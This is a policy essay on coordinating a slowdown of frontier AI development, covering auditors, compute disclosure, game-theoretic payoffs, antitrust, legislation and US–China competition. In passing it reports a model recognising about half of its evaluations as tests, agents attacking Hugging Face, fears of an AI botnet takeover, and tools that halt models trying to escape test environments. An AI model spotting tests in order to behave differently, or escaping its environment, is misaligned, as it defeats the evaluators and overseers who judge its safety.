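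In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR's staff have close social ties to the labs and that Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. Hiring more staff wouldn't fix either problem. An auditor the company can dismiss may hesitate to report a violation, and a company that wanted to break a limit could dismiss the auditor first. Outsiders would notice the dismissal but wouldn't know what it was meant to hide.

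A law could make the auditor harder to dismiss. A draft bill in Congress would have a federal agency license independent verification organizations and require frontier developers to hire one for regular audits, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. When Transformer wrote about it in June, House Democrats had signaled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical.

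### Trade secrets and customer privacy

A complete compute log would be very valuable to a competitor, who could learn from it which methods a lab was testing, how much compute it was using for each and when it began a large training run. Anthropic considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive, and gives evaluators access partly because it doesn't want to publish the details. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the labs are withholding some of the access they promised evaluators because they also have intellectual property to protect.

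Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report on the company's research, and co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what had caused the company's speedup would show others how to go faster. If he is right, publishing too much detail could undermine the slowdown that the disclosure was meant to support.

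Publishing broad shares of compute use after a few weeks' delay would reveal much less than the log. A rival might still guess from a sudden rise in capability research's share that a lab had started a large run, but not what it was training. The auditor would see the details, which would make it a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators may also work for several labs, so *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists trade secrets among the legal risks companies have to manage.

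Customers' data needs separate protection. Some customers pay for a service that doesn't retain what they send. For them, Dean and Larsen's log would keep no transcripts and would record only the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the output fed into training. An auditor could measure this traffic but couldn't read it to find out what it was for, so the audit would have to rely more on account records as more customers chose this option. Keeping every transcript would make the audit more accurate, but hospitals, law firms and other customers with confidential data would have good reason to object.

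## Coordination between companies and between countries

With reliable audits, a lab would know whether its rivals were keeping to a limit on capability research, but competition would still give it a reason to exceed the limit itself.

### Why neither lab wants to slow first

Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. They share it equally if they work at the same speed, but if only one races, it takes 80. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 10 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both race. The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives. Each cell gives Lab A's expected payoff and then Lab B's:

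| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 45, 45 | 16, 64 |
| **Lab A races** | 64, 16 | 35, 35 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 64 by racing and 45 by holding back too. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 35 by racing and 16 by holding back. Lab A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for Lab B. Both therefore race and get 35, though each would have got 45 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

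A lab that pauses gives its rivals time to release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers, as Luisa Rodriguez (2026) of 80,000 Hours explains. She expects pausing to hurt a lab more as AI takes over AI research. A month's pause now puts a lab about a month behind, but it could put the lab several months behind if a rival's AI did all of the rival's research. The payoff of 16 for holding back alone would then fall toward zero.

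### When a lab fears its own model

The table is wrong for a lab that thinks its own next model could cause the catastrophe. Suppose the danger is 50 percent if one lab races and 60 percent if both do. Racing alone is worth 40, less than the 45 each lab gets if both hold back. A lab would still race if its rival did, because it would get 20 instead of 10, but it would prefer to hold back if it could be sure its rival was doing the same. Good verification might therefore be enough to get both labs to hold back, without the penalties that a prisoner's dilemma also requires.

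With these payoffs, racing alone stops being worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 44 percent. The threshold is this high because in the table a catastrophe is no worse than losing the market. If a lab's leaders thought a catastrophe would lower their payoff by another 100, the threshold would fall to 25 percent. Executives who mean what they say about catastrophic risk may therefore need reassurance about their rivals more than they need punishment. This fits OpenAI's complaint in November that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

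Restraint is harder with more labs, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but easier when labs face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the table's values apply to each round, and a lab that breaks an agreement faces a racing rival in every later round. The lab gains 19 at first and loses 10 in each round after that, so it does better by keeping the agreement if it expects at least two more rounds. A round lasts as long as it takes the rival to notice and respond. Compute reports every two weeks would make rounds short, which is another argument for frequent reporting. But the threat of retaliation no longer deters a lab that believes it can win outright before anyone responds, and rapid automated research could lead a lab to believe this.

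### What the labs did alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work without an agreement. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, a pause that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes as having "a real competitive cost". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and trigger a pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that stops a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. Starting in April, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

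OpenAI decided for itself when its pauses should end. Rodriguez reports that outside testers couldn't tell whether OpenAI's new flagship model, Astra, was safe, partly because Astra identified about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway. A pause gives researchers time to collect evidence, but a company under commercial pressure can still end it when the evidence is inconclusive.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models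 were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, but he thought an extra year or two of alignment work with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, labs would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

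### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei's second essay discussed legislation and what Anthropic had done since the first. The company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, it helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

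WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the old rate. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and will make up part of the delay.

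The 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors is harder to value. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If models that advance the frontier finish training about that often, researchers would use an older model than they otherwise would for 14 of every 48 days, or 29 percent of the time. The 60-to-90-day wait Amodei recommends for the industry would always keep them at least one model behind. He says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, but a lab that adopted the longer wait alone would get the worst payoff in the table.

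Tech Trenches is unimpressed, pointing out that Anthropic's products still arrived on schedule. It contrasts the six-week delay with the four months Anthropic held back its Mythos model earlier in the year. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay, though they evidently didn't regard it as a disaster.

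Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligent AI may become. Society could relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set those thresholds using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity is calculated from the loss that Pachocki proposed as a shared measure. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

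OpenAI has begun publishing its perplexity figures so that others can compare their progress with its own. Despite the measure's weaknesses, this gives rivals some of the information they need for joint restraint. But the essay sets no threshold, so nobody can yet comply with or violate the limit on superintelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman described the limit as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

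### Promises that depend on rivals

The labs' written commitments allow for others not slowing down. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. Anthropic had promised to stop training models that reached certain capabilities unless it could be sure they were safe, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown but did not pause alone, according to The Next Web.

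Tech Trenches called the June offer a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. This criticism is fair if a single refusal cancels the whole promise. A better version would relax the limit only as far as the rival had broken it. If the limit on capability research were 20 percent of compute and one lab went to 25 percent, the others could also go to 25, then return to 20 when that lab did.

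Such promises can support restraint, because a lab that races knows its rivals will respond. But they work only if the labs can see what the others are doing. Otherwise, a lab may relax its safeguards because of a rumor, and its rivals may then relax theirs. OpenAI's clause also concerns the release of high-risk systems, but much of the danger could arise inside a lab months before release.

### What antitrust law allows

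US antitrust law lets a company slow down alone but generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He thought officials would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but wouldn't have to join the talks (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*).

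Six days after that essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a lawsuit in a California federal court against the companies that make them. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' open letter from July. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

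Altman's and Musk's replies look like weak evidence of an illegal deal. Neither named a speed, a date or an amount of compute, and OpenAI's one concrete promise was to admit evaluators. A shared cap on capability research would be much riskier legally, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they compete on. Even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to warn against such a cap.

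The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't remove the antitrust risk of coordinating a slowdown. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company can adopt these measures without agreeing with a rival on how fast to develop AI, so they raise few antitrust concerns. But the accord is voluntary and can't change antitrust law. An administration could decline to prosecute companies that coordinated a slowdown, but their customers could still sue. A dependable exemption would have to come from Congress.

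If each lab published its compute shares, the labs could adjust to one another without an agreement. This would be legally safer than a joint cap but still carry some risk, because the plaintiffs already treat a series of public statements as evidence of coordination.

### What Congress could pass

A law that applied to every lab would avoid the antitrust problem and change the payoffs in the table. No lab would have to slow down before the others, and a lab that raced could face penalties greater than its gains.

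Amodei wants a federal law that includes at least risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, waiting periods before labs use new models to help build others, and a power to block models that exceed capability thresholds without better safeguards. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about the states but doubts that required risk assessments would constrain a reluctant company. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses.

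Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gives them at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The number of Republicans they would need depends on what Trump does:

| | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
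|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 senators | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 senators | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 members | up to 40 of 185 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems possible, since Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action on AI. Overriding a veto would take votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a fifth of House Republicans. Republican voters would be less of an obstacle, since almost 80 percent of them want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, according to Wiblin. But he doesn't think two thirds of Congress would support rules strong enough to slow the race.

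He sees better prospects for narrower measures. Large majorities in Congress might tighten export controls, protect whistleblowers, require labs to protect their models from theft, or make companies report incidents to Congress. Leaders could attach some of these measures to the annual defense act or a government funding bill, which are harder for a president to veto. Committees could also make lab employees testify under oath about which models they are training and how much compute they use. This wouldn't require the president's signature, and it could give the public better figures than the labs have volunteered.

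None of this would cap capability research. Wiblin expects a cap to require another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, and he wants supporters to draft good legislation beforehand. A law written in the weeks after a disaster could easily restrict whatever caused it but leave most AI research unrestricted.

### How far behind China is

The main objection to a US law is that Chinese labs wouldn't have to follow it. In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined how a slowdown at US labs would affect Chinese AI. It estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind US ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't benefit from US work.

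The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares models' public release dates. US labs often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The article's estimate of the true US lead is therefore about two months longer, closer to nine months.

The second figure relies on the Institute for Progress, which started from the gap in compute. The top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the US labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one, shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

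ChinaTalk suspects that following the US is worth somewhat more than that. Chinese labs can also wait for data and training tasks to become cheaper, copy methods that US labs have already tested, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another.

US labs are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defenses have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The labs can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model for programming still has to see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese labs can test that code and train on whatever works. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

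### What a US slowdown would do to the lead

Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so if each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same amount to the lead, a doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

$$\text{lead in months, without drafting} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{US compute}}{\text{Chinese compute}}\right)$$

This gives a rough idea of what would be lost under a cap. The next table applies the formula to a case where US labs cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent of compute and Chinese labs change nothing. The lower ratio, 6.4, is derived from the AI Futures Project's figures for the compute that US and Chinese companies bought in 2025.

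| US compute advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead without drafting after the US cut |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 7.4 months |
| 6.4 times | 8.7 months | 3.1 months |

Chinese labs wouldn't overtake US labs in either case, because US labs would still use more compute for research even after the reduction. Drafting would shrink the 7.4-month US lead further, to 3.7 months if it still halved the lead, or to less than one month if it were still worth six and a half months.

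This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it. That conclusion is much less secure at the lower ratio, where the lead would be short even if nobody copied anything. The conclusion depends more on the ratio than on any detail of the cap, and public estimates of Chinese compute are poor.

When US models improve more slowly, Chinese labs have fewer new ideas and outputs to copy, so they also slow down as they get closer to the frontier. If US labs instead keep building at full speed but test finished models for six months before releasing them, Chinese labs get that material six months later, and the real gap might stay the same or even grow. This weakens the claim that every safety requirement shrinks the US lead over China.

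### The case for staying ahead

Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that America must win the AI race with China, and that AI will drive military affairs as well as growth and innovation. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in developing and using AI because the leaders can shape the rules, and that democracies mainly have to avoid squandering their advantage. If they lost the lead, they could therefore also lose the power to make others build AI carefully.

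The US lead over China is six or seven months, which is short compared with the delays that supporters of pacing want. A 20 percent cap could set a US lab back by up to ten months if its fleet keeps quadrupling every year. The reply that Chinese labs would slow down too assumes that they couldn't find the next improvements themselves. Brookings describes them as held back by export controls and limited capital, but those limits could ease if Huawei made more chips, Beijing put more money into the labs, or a trade deal loosened the controls. Once US labs had slowed down and investors had adjusted, speeding up again would take time.

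China could erase the US lead by stealing models, without doing any research of its own. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of US models, the numbers that training produces. A country with a stolen copy could use it for automated research immediately and without a cap, while the lab that built it waited 60 to 90 days. This risk is greatest if AI research accelerates as quickly as supporters of pacing fear, because a short period without limits could then matter more than years of earlier progress.

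These are good reasons for the United States to secure its models before it accepts a long slowdown, but weaker reasons against a short one. A stolen model still needs chips to run, and a Chinese lab with a sixteenth of its US rivals' combined compute could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. If US labs had almost no security, racing wouldn't preserve the lead either, because each better model could also be stolen. A dangerous American model would also endanger Americans, and anyone arguing for racing has to count that risk as well as the risk of coming second.

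Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and complains that Amodei hasn't said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. The answer would show whether China is Amodei's main reason for opposing a pause or one of several.

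### Talks with China

As a first step, the US and Chinese governments agreed in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November. The hotline could keep one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

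Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much enthusiasm for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

The newspaper's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls. Wiblin argues that tighter controls would strengthen the US position in treaty talks. They would also give the United States a larger lead and so more room to slow down alone. But they make it harder to persuade Chinese officials that pacing is about safety, and Beijing has already threatened countermeasures against the rule on renting chips abroad.

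The main treaty proposals are still the AI Futures Project's Plan A and MIRI's international halt. A treaty that allowed some capability research would have to set how much each country could do. If the United States and China each limited it to 20 percent of their compute, US labs would keep their 16-fold advantage, and China would be agreeing to stay behind. If both had the same absolute limit, the United States would give up the advantage that its export controls are meant to protect. A halt would postpone this dispute, but the two countries would still have to agree on how much research each could do after it ended.

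The two governments could begin with rules that don't affect who is ahead. Both could promise to report escaped agents, protect their most dangerous models from theft by third parties, and wait a fixed number of days before using a new model in AI research. Inspectors would find the waiting period hard to check in either country. But a government that saw the other keep the easier promises would have some reason to trust it with a limit on compute.
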